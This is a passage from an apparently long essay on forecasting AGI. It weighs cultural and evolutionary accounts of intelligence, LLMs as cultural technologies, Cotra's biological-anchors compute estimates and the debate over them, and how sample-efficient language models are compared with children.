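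The example also shows how much depends on a ratio nobody has measured for Tasmanian tools. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' toolkits reflect the demands of their environment, and that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for theirs. Other archaeologists have suggested that hunting seals was a better use of time than fishing, and that people needed fewer bone tools for making clothes once the climate had warmed. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that the model assumes people learn from the best practitioner on the island, when in many small societies they learn mostly from their parents. Henrich and others replied that the result doesn't require that assumption. They said it depends on the number of people who exchange knowledge, which may differ from the number living in a place.

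Field studies also conflict on whether larger populations have more complex tools. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Contact with other islands seemed to matter too. Yap, which had fewer than 5,000 people but frequent contact, had 43 kinds, while the more isolated Manus, with 13,000 people, had 28. But Mark Collard and colleagues found that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted how complex toolkits were, and population size did not.

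Experiments can hold the environment constant while varying how many people each participant can learn from. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people design virtual arrowheads and fishing nets on a computer, and the larger groups were better at preserving and improving the designs. Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues passed an image-editing task down ten generations of participants. Those who could learn from five predecessors improved steadily, while those who had only one did not. But Nicolas Fay and colleagues got a different result in a similar experiment, in which 543 people made paper planes. The planes flew farther over the generations only if each person learned from one predecessor. People with two or four predecessors had access to better planes but didn't benefit, perhaps because there was too much to remember.

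The Tasmanian case is therefore a poor basis for any general law, and larger populations do not always have better technology. The best remaining evidence for the cultural explanation is the research on copying and the fact that no single person knows how to make most of the things people use.

### Opposite conclusions about machines

Neither explanation of human success would show whether AGI is near, even if it were entirely correct, because each can support an early date or a late one.

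| If the main cause was | A reason to expect AGI sooner | A reason to expect AGI later |
|---|---|---|
| The brain | Larger networks may gain abilities as larger brains did | Human brains may have a design that networks lack |
| Culture | Text already stores much of what culture built up | Progress may need social learning and long trial in the world |

The cultural argument for a late arrival of AGI is that a machine with a brain as good as Burke's or Wills's would be as helpless as they were in an unfamiliar setting, because it would lack what a community had learned there by trial and error. On this view, developers would need multiple machines that learn from people and from each other, and that try things out for long enough to accumulate knowledge of their own. Computers can't speed up some of this learning, such as waiting for a harvest or the results of a five-year medical trial.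 Mitchell's claim that individual intelligence depends heavily on society also supports this view.

The cultural argument for an early date is that machines don't have to repeat this history. Ted Underwood, who studies literature with computers, observes that AI advanced over the past decade because models learned to imitate vast collections of text and images, not because researchers discovered the core of intelligence. This route to general ability makes more sense if much of that ability lies in culture than if it comes mainly from a special kind of brain. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call LLMs "the cultural ratchet made computationally active".

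The argument is strong for written knowledge. An LLM trained on botany and chemistry might well have shown Burke and Wills how to make nardoo safe to eat. But the Yandruwandha passed on the recipe through practice and speech, so a model could not have learned it from text until somebody wrote it down. Much skilled work, from nursing to repairing old machinery, still depends on unwritten knowledge.

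Machines might also accumulate new culture faster than people. Evans and colleagues describe how an AI agent can already make copies of itself, give each a different part of a problem and combine the results. They expect the next large increase in intelligence to come from societies of people and machines, as they think earlier ones came from larger social groups, language and writing. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, as part of a system that was, in effect, more intelligent than he was. They don't estimate how fast a society of machines would learn compared with a human one.

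Henrich wrote his formula for people, but it also helps show how machines could improve. Copying a file loses nothing, so α would be zero, and skill would improve in a population of any size, even a single machine. Going from a thousand copies to a million would not quite double the improvement in each generation. Shorter generations would help more, because a machine can pass on a technique in seconds, while a person may need years.

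Copies of one model tend to try similar solutions and make similar mistakes, which would keep β small and could cancel much of this advantage. Evans and colleagues point to a partial remedy. They found that models trained to reason produce something like a debate among different points of view, and that the models began to do this when researchers rewarded them only for accurate answers. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) leaves open whether LLMs will mostly preserve the norms and biases in their training data and reproduce them worldwide, or produce new combinations that lead to substantial innovation.

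The other limit is that a group can keep its best attempt only if it can tell which attempt was best. In programming that often takes seconds, so copies of a model that share what they learn could quickly get far ahead of people. In farming, medicine or child-rearing, they would have to wait for results as people do. Today's models also have fixed connection strengths while in use, so one copy's discovery reaches the others only through shared notes or further training. The cultural explanation therefore suggests very uneven progress, with machines advancing fastest where they can test ideas quickly.

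### Language models as cultural technologies

Some supporters of the cultural explanation think that LLMs have the knowledge people have accumulated but not the ability to add to it. The political scientist Henry Farrell, Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans make this case in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They compare LLMs to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarizes what millions of buyers and sellers know, although no one would call the price intelligent. An LLM summarizes a huge body of text and lets users reorganize it. A person who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is, in effect, using what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote.

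They contrast such technologies with people and other animals, who perceive a changing world, build models of it, revise them with new evidence and set themselves new goals. Culture depends on individuals who do this, because "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." They think more data and computing power will not turn LLMs into such agents. They grant that some future artificial system could have these abilities, since human brains do. So the argument implies a late date for AGI only if developers keep building LLMs and little else, or if the missing abilities are hard to add.

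Shalizi (2025) more bluntly describes LLMs as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". Gopnik stresses the difference between imitation and innovation. She spoke to filmmakers and writers at an event supported by the John Templeton Foundation. According to the foundation, she said that four-year-olds are incredibly good at thinking of something new when a situation requires it, that adults are less good, and that large models are "terrible" at it. She compared AI to the stone soup folktale, in which travelers claim to make soup from stones while the villagers add all the ingredients.

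The view explains much about LLMs, including why they know so much and why they depend on people to write text, label data and rate outputs. It also gives a reason to expect them to struggle with novelty. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi argue that training a statistical model to do well on average sacrifices performance in rare situations, so a model will tend to do worse with "anything genuinely novel".

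### Transmission and discovery in 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 are the obvious test of this view. In May, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem by disproving a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. Kucharski's *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying that he would have "recommended acceptance without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the paper to a leading journal. OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

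These results refute the claim that LLMs only retrieve information, and the general claim that they can't produce anything new, because nobody had written the proofs down. They are less damaging to the 2025 paper, which predicted that large models might find patterns "invisible to any particular human" by connecting distant parts of human knowledge. The unit distance result fits that prediction well because it joined two areas of mathematics, but the Unique Games proof fits less well because it introduced a new construction. One could also call that proof a recombination of older ideas, but then most human mathematics would count as transmission too.

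A more defensible version of the view is that machines answer questions that people have set. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI saying that Astra "isn’t building new branches of mathematics". In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Collas (2026) goes further, arguing that theorems were only ever a by-product of mathematics and that its real product is human understanding. That may be right about what mathematicians value, but a forecast concerns what machines can do. A society can also use results that no member fully understands, as the Sumerian scribe's society did.

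Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans have not all moved in the same direction since their 2025 paper. In March 2026, before the unit distance result, Evans, writing with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, still treated LLMs as compressed human culture, but the three also described AI agents as members of a new kind of society and said that an intelligence explosion was already under way. Farrell and Shalizi restated the original view in May. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, an essay online by mid-July, Gopnik (2026) used three stories, about a golem, stone soup and a digital child, to explain what AI still can't do.

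At the event with the filmmakers, before the unit distance result, Gopnik named something that would change her mind. She said that a system would be more like a two-year-old's intelligence if it could explore "the actual external world" on its own and revise its beliefs accordingly. A proof does not meet this condition, but mathematics does give a machine something like a world to explore, because the machine can try a step, learn from a proof checker that the step fails and try another. This is discovery by trial and error, which is more than the transmission of culture. Mathematics cannot supply experience of materials, living things or other people. An AI system that chose its own laboratory experiments, ran them and changed its theory when they failed would come much closer to Gopnik's condition, and would count against the cultural-technology view far more than another theorem would.

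## What evolution implies about how hard AGI is to build

Natural selection took more than half a billion years to get from the first nerve cells to the human brain. Some people argue that engineers can build a general intelligence because evolution produced one without foresight. Others expect machines to master recently evolved abilities, such as mathematics, before ancient ones, such as walking. Researchers have also estimated how much computation brains and evolution performed, and used those estimates to forecast when AGI will arrive.

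### The existence proof

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought animal minds should give engineers the same confidence about intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers based the argument on two premises, that evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means and that if evolution can do that, people can probably do it too before long.

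Hardly anyone in this debate denies that the argument shows AGI is possible. The "before long" part of its conclusion needs more support. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that this part depends on a hidden assumption that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce.

The existence of people is weaker evidence for that assumption than it seems. Intelligent beings would find that evolution had produced them whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10^1000, because nobody is around to ask the question on the planets where evolution failed. This observation selection effect matters to engineers because evolution's method would not be worth copying if it succeeded so rarely.

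How far the effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with a coin toss. God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if the coin lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favors theories on which more observers exist. Before you saw your room number, tails was a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Your room number favors heads by the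 same factor, so the two results are equally likely.

If the Self-Indication Assumption is right, the argument from evolution is very strong, because the assumption favors theories with more observers like us, and there would be far more of them if intelligence evolved easily. But the assumption also makes biological evidence almost irrelevant. Even if all the other evidence favored extremely hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt the assumption. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our existence doesn't favor either theory, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere in the history of life.

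Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages acquire the same ability independently, provides some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Every observer will find that its own ancestors acquired whatever intelligence requires, but nothing guarantees that other lineages did too. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So complex learning and tool use did not require a uniquely lucky event once simple nervous systems existed.

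Shulman and Bostrom point out limits to this evidence. An octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution could never have built up to human reasoning, just as improving a chess program's play could never enable it to practice law. The wormlike ancestor may also have had a rare and lucky feature that all its clever descendants inherited. No other living species has reached the human level, although humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche that would favor it.

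The timing of evolution gives a further clue. Suppose someone has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and you hear only about the people who succeed. Even a lock that would take a million years on average opens in about 12 to 18 minutes in the successful attempts, because attempts that take too long fail. The hard locks therefore all seem to take about the same time, and about that much time is left at the end of the hour.

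The evolution of intelligence may have required "hard steps," each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion, so intelligence took about 80% of the available time. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or about 21%, of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. With fifty, the figure would be about one in 70,000. There were probably a few hard steps at most, and it is very unlikely that more than one of them fell in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor.

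The same timing is also evidence against intelligence evolving very easily. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than planets become uninhabitable, people should have appeared earlier in Earth's history. The origin of life or of the first neurons may therefore have required rare luck, which engineers don't have to repeat, but the evidence suggests that the later stages were not extraordinarily difficult.

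AI now provides evidence that does not have this problem. A selection effect can mislead people about how likely their own origin was, but it did not guarantee that the neural networks they built would learn to converse and prove theorems. The argument from evolution was important in 2012, when no network could do either, but today it matters mainly for the abilities machines still lack.

### Why theorems came before housework

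Many of those abilities involve moving around and handling objects, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec explained the paradox by how long each ability has been evolving. Natural selection has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while he thought abstract reasoning was probably less than 100,000 years old. People therefore have elaborate, unconscious machinery for catching a ball but only makeshift machinery for algebra. An ability's age also affects the standard for machines. Nearly everyone is superb at crossing rough ground and poor at long multiplication, so a machine has to be much better at walking than at arithmetic to impress people.

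Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the brain's methods for general reasoning leave a great deal of room for improvement because they are much younger than neurons. The enzyme that makes most of a cell's chemical fuel is over 1.5 billion years old and may waste almost no energy, but he estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the laws of physics allow.

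If evolution added mathematics to an ape's abilities so quickly, perhaps those older abilities were the difficult part. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that reasoning and language would be fairly simple once a machine could perceive and act in the world. He therefore advised researchers to start with robots that behaved like insects and work upward. The proofs of 2026 count heavily against this advice as a rule for all of AI, because machines reached research mathematics without first learning to walk. They may have been able to skip the earlier stages only because they learned from text written by people who had gone through them.

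Moravec's paradox is also less reliable than its fame suggests. The usual examples are a biased sample, because people remark on a machine that beats grandmasters and can't fold a towel, but not on tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both. AI progress hasn't neatly followed the order the paradox predicts, either. Neural networks matched people at sorting photographs into categories around 2015, about a decade before AI could do research mathematics, although vision is far older than mathematics and so should have been harder to automate.

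A shortage of data could explain the slow progress of robots without reference to evolution. People have written down an enormous amount of mathematics and law but recorded very little of what their fingers feel when they tie a shoelace. A robot that practices in the real world also learns slowly and breaks things, and no amount of training can make up for a clumsy mechanical hand. Computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle. As Yudkowsky observes, if hardware as powerful as a brain were enough, supercomputers should have matched a spider's agility and vision long ago.

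The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If movement is hard because it depends on hundreds of millions of years of refinement, robots will probably stay behind for a long time. If the problem is a lack of data, they could improve quickly once companies have large fleets of robots or good enough simulations. Some progress favors the second explanation. In 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in American cities, and a robot from the company Physical Intelligence could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it made mistakes.

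Even so, no robot in late 2026 can do all the physical work an ordinary adult can. AI has managed a café, but with human staff. This gap hardly matters if AGI is defined only by cognitive tasks, as Hassabis defines it. If AGI must meet Simon's old standard of doing any work a person can do, the gap could delay it by years, though how long ago an ability evolved is a poor guide to the length of the delay.

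### Turning biology into a number

Moravec also predicted that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. From what he knew of the retina, he estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to be that fast by then. They were, but nobody had built human-level AI. His calculation left out the work of finding the right program to run on those computers.

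Ajeya Cotra tried to include that cost in *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, a draft report she wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy. A biological anchor is an estimate of the computation AGI needs, based on brains, human lifetimes or evolution. She was forecasting "transformative AI," which would make the economy grow about ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years. She thought a model that could do any remote employee's work as well and as cheaply would be enough. Such a model would be close to AGI, though she allowed that a somewhat less capable one might also be enough.

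All of Cotra's anchors depend on her estimate of the brain's speed in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. She explained the estimate in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. Each connection between neurons passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP. The brain has at least 10^14 connections, which gives roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. It has about a thousand times fewer neurons, so whatever happens inside them adds little unless it is a thousand times more complicated than what happens at a connection. Cotra put the uncertainty at a couple of powers of ten.

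Her lowest anchor is the computation one brain performs while a person grows up. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so the sum is:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The highest is the computation in all the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries since neurons first evolved. Most of these animals were tiny, so Cotra used a nematode worm as the average. She assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that each performed about 10,000 FLOP per second:

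10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The period since the first neurons is really 2 to 4 × 10^16 seconds, depending on whether they appeared 600 million or 1.2 billion years ago, but a factor of four hardly matters when the two anchors differ by a factor of 10^17. The lifetime anchor assumes that engineers can write down a baby's learning procedure, and the evolution anchor assumes that they must repeat the whole search that produced it.

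Shulman and Bostrom had estimated that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second to repeat evolution by simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year. The inputs they list, however, give a low end nearer 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. But much of evolution's selection was for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. They thought a deliberate search for intelligence might need 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude less computation, and had no good way to decide which.

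Counting only neurons could also make the evolution anchor too low, because a simulation of evolution would have to include the animals' environment too. If the environment received as much computation as Cotra's figure allows for neurons, 10^25 FLOP per second, there would be about 20 billion FLOP per second for each square meter of the Earth's surface, perhaps enough for simple physics, but only 10,000 for each worm. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that such realism was necessary. An artificial world designed to reward reasoning might work better and need much less computation.

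Cotra gave the most weight to anchors between these extremes. They assume a neural network that does about 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her figure for the brain, because human inventions tend to be less efficient than evolved organs. A camera, for example, is bulkier than an eye and sees less. The cost of training then depends on how many pieces of feedback the network needs and how long it must wait for each:

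training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per piece of feedback × number of pieces

Cotra's results imply that the network would need roughly 10^14 pieces of feedback. If it gets useful feedback every 30 seconds, training takes about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. If each piece takes a year, as it might in running a business, training takes about 3 × 10^37 FLOP, a million times as much. She called the wait for each piece of feedback the horizon length, and considered it the most important uncertainty after the speed of the brain.

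Cotra raised the lifetime figure above the raw sum of 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the report put the requirement at about 10^27 FLOP and ended with a median of about 10^28, ten thousand times the raw sum. She raised it partly because, again, human designs are less efficient than nature's. She also told Filan that machine-learning models had always needed more experience than people to learn a task, and that if a transformative model cost only a million dollars to train, somebody would probably have built one. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%. She left the evolution anchor at 10^41 FLOP and gave it 10%, and she kept another 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

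Cotra then estimated when a company could afford each amount, given trends in spending, chip prices and the efficiency of training methods. Her median estimate for transformative AI was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, with about an 8% chance before 2030 and 78% before 2100. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the particular numbers were still "very much in flux".

### What happened when models passed the lifetime figure

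OpenAI used about 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. In 2022, according to Epoch AI, Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train its language model PaLM. That is more than Cotra's raw figure for a human lifetime. PaLM could explain jokes and write short programs, but it was plainly not AGI.

Companies rarely disclose how much computation they use to train their newest models, so recent figures are estimates. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) reports that the computation in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Six years of such growth from GPT-3 gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The largest models have therefore used hundreds of times as much computation as a growing brain, if the 10^15 estimate is right, but less than a hundred-trillionth of the evolution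 figure.

PaLM showed that 10^24 FLOP was not enough to reach human intelligence with the training methods of 2022. The same amount could still be enough with a different method, because every adult has reached human intelligence with it if the estimate of the brain's speed is correct. But this lifetime figure leaves out the evolution that prepared the brain for learning. So PaLM's result is better evidence about how those methods compared with a child's learning than about the minimum compute that intelligence requires.

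A fair comparison with Cotra's adjusted anchors also has to account for better training methods, because she stated her requirements in terms of what developers could do in 2020. According to Alexander, training becomes about three times as efficient each year. Together with the growth in computation, this multiplies "effective compute" by about 10.7 a year, so the frontier in 2026 corresponds to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is already above the adjusted lifetime anchor. The table shows how long it would take to reach the remaining anchors at this pace, and at the slower pace of 3.6 times a year that Cotra's report implied.

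| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight | Years from 2026 at 10.7 times a year | Years at 3.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted | 10^28 | 5% | Passed | Passed |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% | 3 | 5 |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% | 4 | 7 |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 5 | 10 |
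| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% | 8 | 14 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 11 | 21 |

These are not forecasts, because neither rate can last indefinitely. Cotra assumed that nobody would spend more than 1% of the largest country's annual output on a training run, and that chip prices would eventually stop falling. But the table shows why it now matters less which of the middle anchors is right. They differ by a factor of 100,000 in computation, which growth at the recent pace would cover in only about five years.

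Cotra's horizon is how long training has to wait for useful feedback. Alexander confuses this with how long a task takes a person when he argues that experience has already ruled out the shortest horizon, because AI can do most tasks that take a person seconds and still isn't AGI. A model that learned from quick feedback may still be able to do long tasks. AI agents now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day, although their training began with predicting one token at a time. This is some evidence that AGI will not need the longest horizons, at least for work that resembles programming.

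### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky thinks the method cannot work with any anchor. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they use computation in equally different ways, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either produces intelligence.

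In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware AGI requires at each level of knowledge. People can plot the growth of hardware but not of knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how knowledge changes the hardware requirement. Because knowledge mostly accumulates, he expects any estimate of the required hardware based on present methods to be too high. He considers the evolution figure absurd because it is an estimate of the hardware needed to design a mind with no idea of how to do it.

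Cotra's report assumed that better methods would halve the necessary computation every two or three years. Yudkowsky replied that new ideas do more than reduce the computation that old methods need. If that were all they did, someone using only the techniques of 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computation that AlphaGo used. He thought this implausible, because the methods that let researchers train very deep networks did not yet exist. His objection is a good one for long-range forecasts, because "effective compute" makes most sense when developers are improving a single approach, and a forecast for 2050 has to cover approaches nobody has invented.

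Karnofsky (2021) answered for Open Philanthropy, which he helped to lead, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He said that most of the objection attacked a claim the report had not made. Cotra estimated when one expensive route to AGI would become affordable, without assuming that AGI would come from the methods of 2020. If somebody found a cheaper route first, AGI would arrive sooner, so the anchors give something like a soft upper limit on the date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting such a limit.

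An upper limit of this kind holds only if the method it assumes would work. Yudkowsky doubted this, suspecting that if developers enlarged the GPT design to the size of a brain, its loss would level off not far beyond GPT-3, with results like those he expected of GPT-4 "but not much better". That now looks wrong. Figures OpenAI published in November 2026 show that its models' loss changed little for almost three years after GPT-4 but then fell well below GPT-4's, and language models went on to prove famous theorems. This is an imperfect test of his prediction because developers also added training by reward, but today's models are still closely based on the design he doubted.

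The evolution anchor has a different weakness as an upper limit. It assumes that repeating Earth's history once would be enough to produce intelligence. If Earth was extremely lucky, the compute needed would include evolution on all the planets where it failed to produce intelligence, and 10^41 FLOP would be far too low. The evidence from octopuses, crows and hard steps makes this less likely but does not exclude it.

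Yudkowsky also mentioned a joke known as Platt's law, that people always predict AI will arrive in 30 years. Cotra's 2020 report had given a median of 2050. Karnofsky replied that the historical record didn't fit the law closely and that the report didn't push its readers toward one answer. His own median was 40 years away, while some people who had studied the same analysis expected transformative AI within 15. This defends the report against the charge of repeating a habitual forecast, but it also shows how much readers' forecasts depended on their own judgment as well as the report's calculations. In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman objected mainly to the way the report combined so many different anchors.

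In 2022, two years after her original forecast, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to set off the larger change. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Cotra and Davidson made their largest error in forecasting how fast training methods would improve. They expected efficiency to rise by about 30% each year, and it actually rose by about 200%. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were roughly right. Cotra had based her efficiency figure mainly on a study of how much less computation newer programs needed to match a 2012 image classifier, then lowered it because she thought progress toward transformative AI would be slower. She had also said she had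 researched this part of the model least. When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave a date of 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that models based on computation now generally center on the 2030s.

Alexander thinks this history favors Cotra's method, because correcting one or two inputs gives a forecast that seems reasonable today, and no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. This test is weaker than it sounds, since AGI has no agreed arrival date to check the corrected forecast against. The history also supports part of Yudkowsky's case. He had said that growing knowledge would make estimates based on present methods too high, and faster growth in knowledge is the main reason the date moved. The forecast changed by about twenty years between 2020 and 2026 for reasons unrelated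 to biology, since the speed of the brain and the age of the first neurons stayed the same.

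## How much experience people, animals and machines need to learn

If Cotra's estimate of the brain's speed is right, the largest AI models have used hundreds of times as much computation as a growing child's brain. The difference in experience is far greater. LLMs seem to be much less sample-efficient than people, meaning that they need much more experience to reach a given level of skill. Deflationists take this as a sign that the models lack something essential. Others reply that the usual comparison leaves out most of what a child is born with and perceives.

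### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, according to a 2017 study by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues cited in *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). At that rate, they hear 26 to 91 million words by age 13. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives a higher figure of about 50 million words by age five, which would mean about 130 million by 13 at the same rate. A reasonable round estimate for age 13 is 100 million words.

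Bazin and colleagues say that developers typically train LLMs on trillions of words. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish exact figures, but the Chinese company Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the ratio is:

36 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 27 trillion words

27 trillion words ÷ 100 million words = 270,000

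Qwen3 therefore learned from about 270,000 childhoods' worth of words. That figure rises to about a million using the lowest estimate of how many words a child hears, and falls to about 200,000 using the highest.

Some of the ratio, however, reflects how much more the model learned than a 13-year-old, rather than how slowly it learned. Alibaba's text covered 119 languages and dialects and a great deal of computer code, and no 13-year-old knows more than a small fraction of what was in it. A fairer test is to give a model only as much text as a child hears and see what it can do.

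### Training models on a child's ration

In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest held every year since 2023, researchers train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organizers supply a collection that includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles. One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

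GPT-BERT, the best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, scored 81% on BLiMP, a test of grammar, after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score almost 90%. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) also found in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some of the small models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. These results show that a language model doesn't need trillions of words to learn this much grammar.

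The small models did much worse on other tests. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", not the first, to the front. Models trained on up to 50 million words hardly beat guessing on questions of this kind, and training on more words didn't help. They also scored only slightly above chance on a test of basic knowledge about the world. Progress in the contest has been slow. Entrants submitted 32 models in 2025, but none in the 100-million-word track did better overall than GPT-BERT, which had won the year before.

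Efforts to train language models more the way children learn have mostly disappointed. Replacing encyclopedia articles with speech addressed to children brings no consistent gain, and neither does presenting simple sentences first. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported that no entry trained on pictures as well as text beat the organizers' own models. In the 2025 challenge, entrants could let a larger model correct or grade their model's writing, but this worked less well than training on text alone. The most reliable gains have come from changing the network's design and what it has to predict, as *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reported for the first round of the challenge.

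Bazin and colleagues conclude that LLMs and infants learn language by different computations, because if the computations were the same, text that resembles a child's experience should help the models more than it does. This is plausible, but speech addressed to children may matter less than it seems. Tsimane children, who grow up in a community of foragers and farmers, hear very little of it and still learn their language.

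The contest favors machines because a model may be trained on the same text ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. But it also understates what machines could do, since most entrants are academics with small budgets. In the second round, models that used more computation scored higher even though the amount of text was fixed, and the organizers then limited how many times a model could be trained on the same text. Nobody has shown what a leading company could achieve with 100 million words if it spent as much as it does on its main models. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese for the fourth round, in 2026. The results may show whether the earlier findings were peculiar to English.

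### Why some researchers think models learn badly

Joscha Bach, who helped pioneer AGI research, sees learning from less reading as a sign of intelligence. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us" and would learn and reason better than people despite having read far less. *Creating Intelligence* (Overmann, 2026) similarly argues that children are as intelligent as adults and have just had less training data, so speed of learning is a better measure of intelligence than knowledge. By this standard, no LLM trained on trillions of words could count as AGI. But how much a system had to read matters little to an employer who wants it to draft contracts.

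Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award, objects more to what LLMs learn from than to how much. In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that intelligence consists in achieving goals and that animals learn by acting and seeing what happens. A squirrel that misjudges a jump jumps differently next time. In pretraining, an LLM instead sees a situation and what a person wrote next, so Sutton thinks it learns to predict people rather than the world. The finished model's connection strengths don't change when a user replies in a way it didn't predict. Because Sutton considers language "just a small veneer on the surface," he thinks that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

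Patel replied that developers do give LLMs goals by rewarding them for solving math problems. Sutton answered that math is a special case because its rules are known, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. Patel also raised Henrich's argument that people have to copy skills nobody could work out alone, such as hunting seals in the Arctic. Sutton accepted this but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error.

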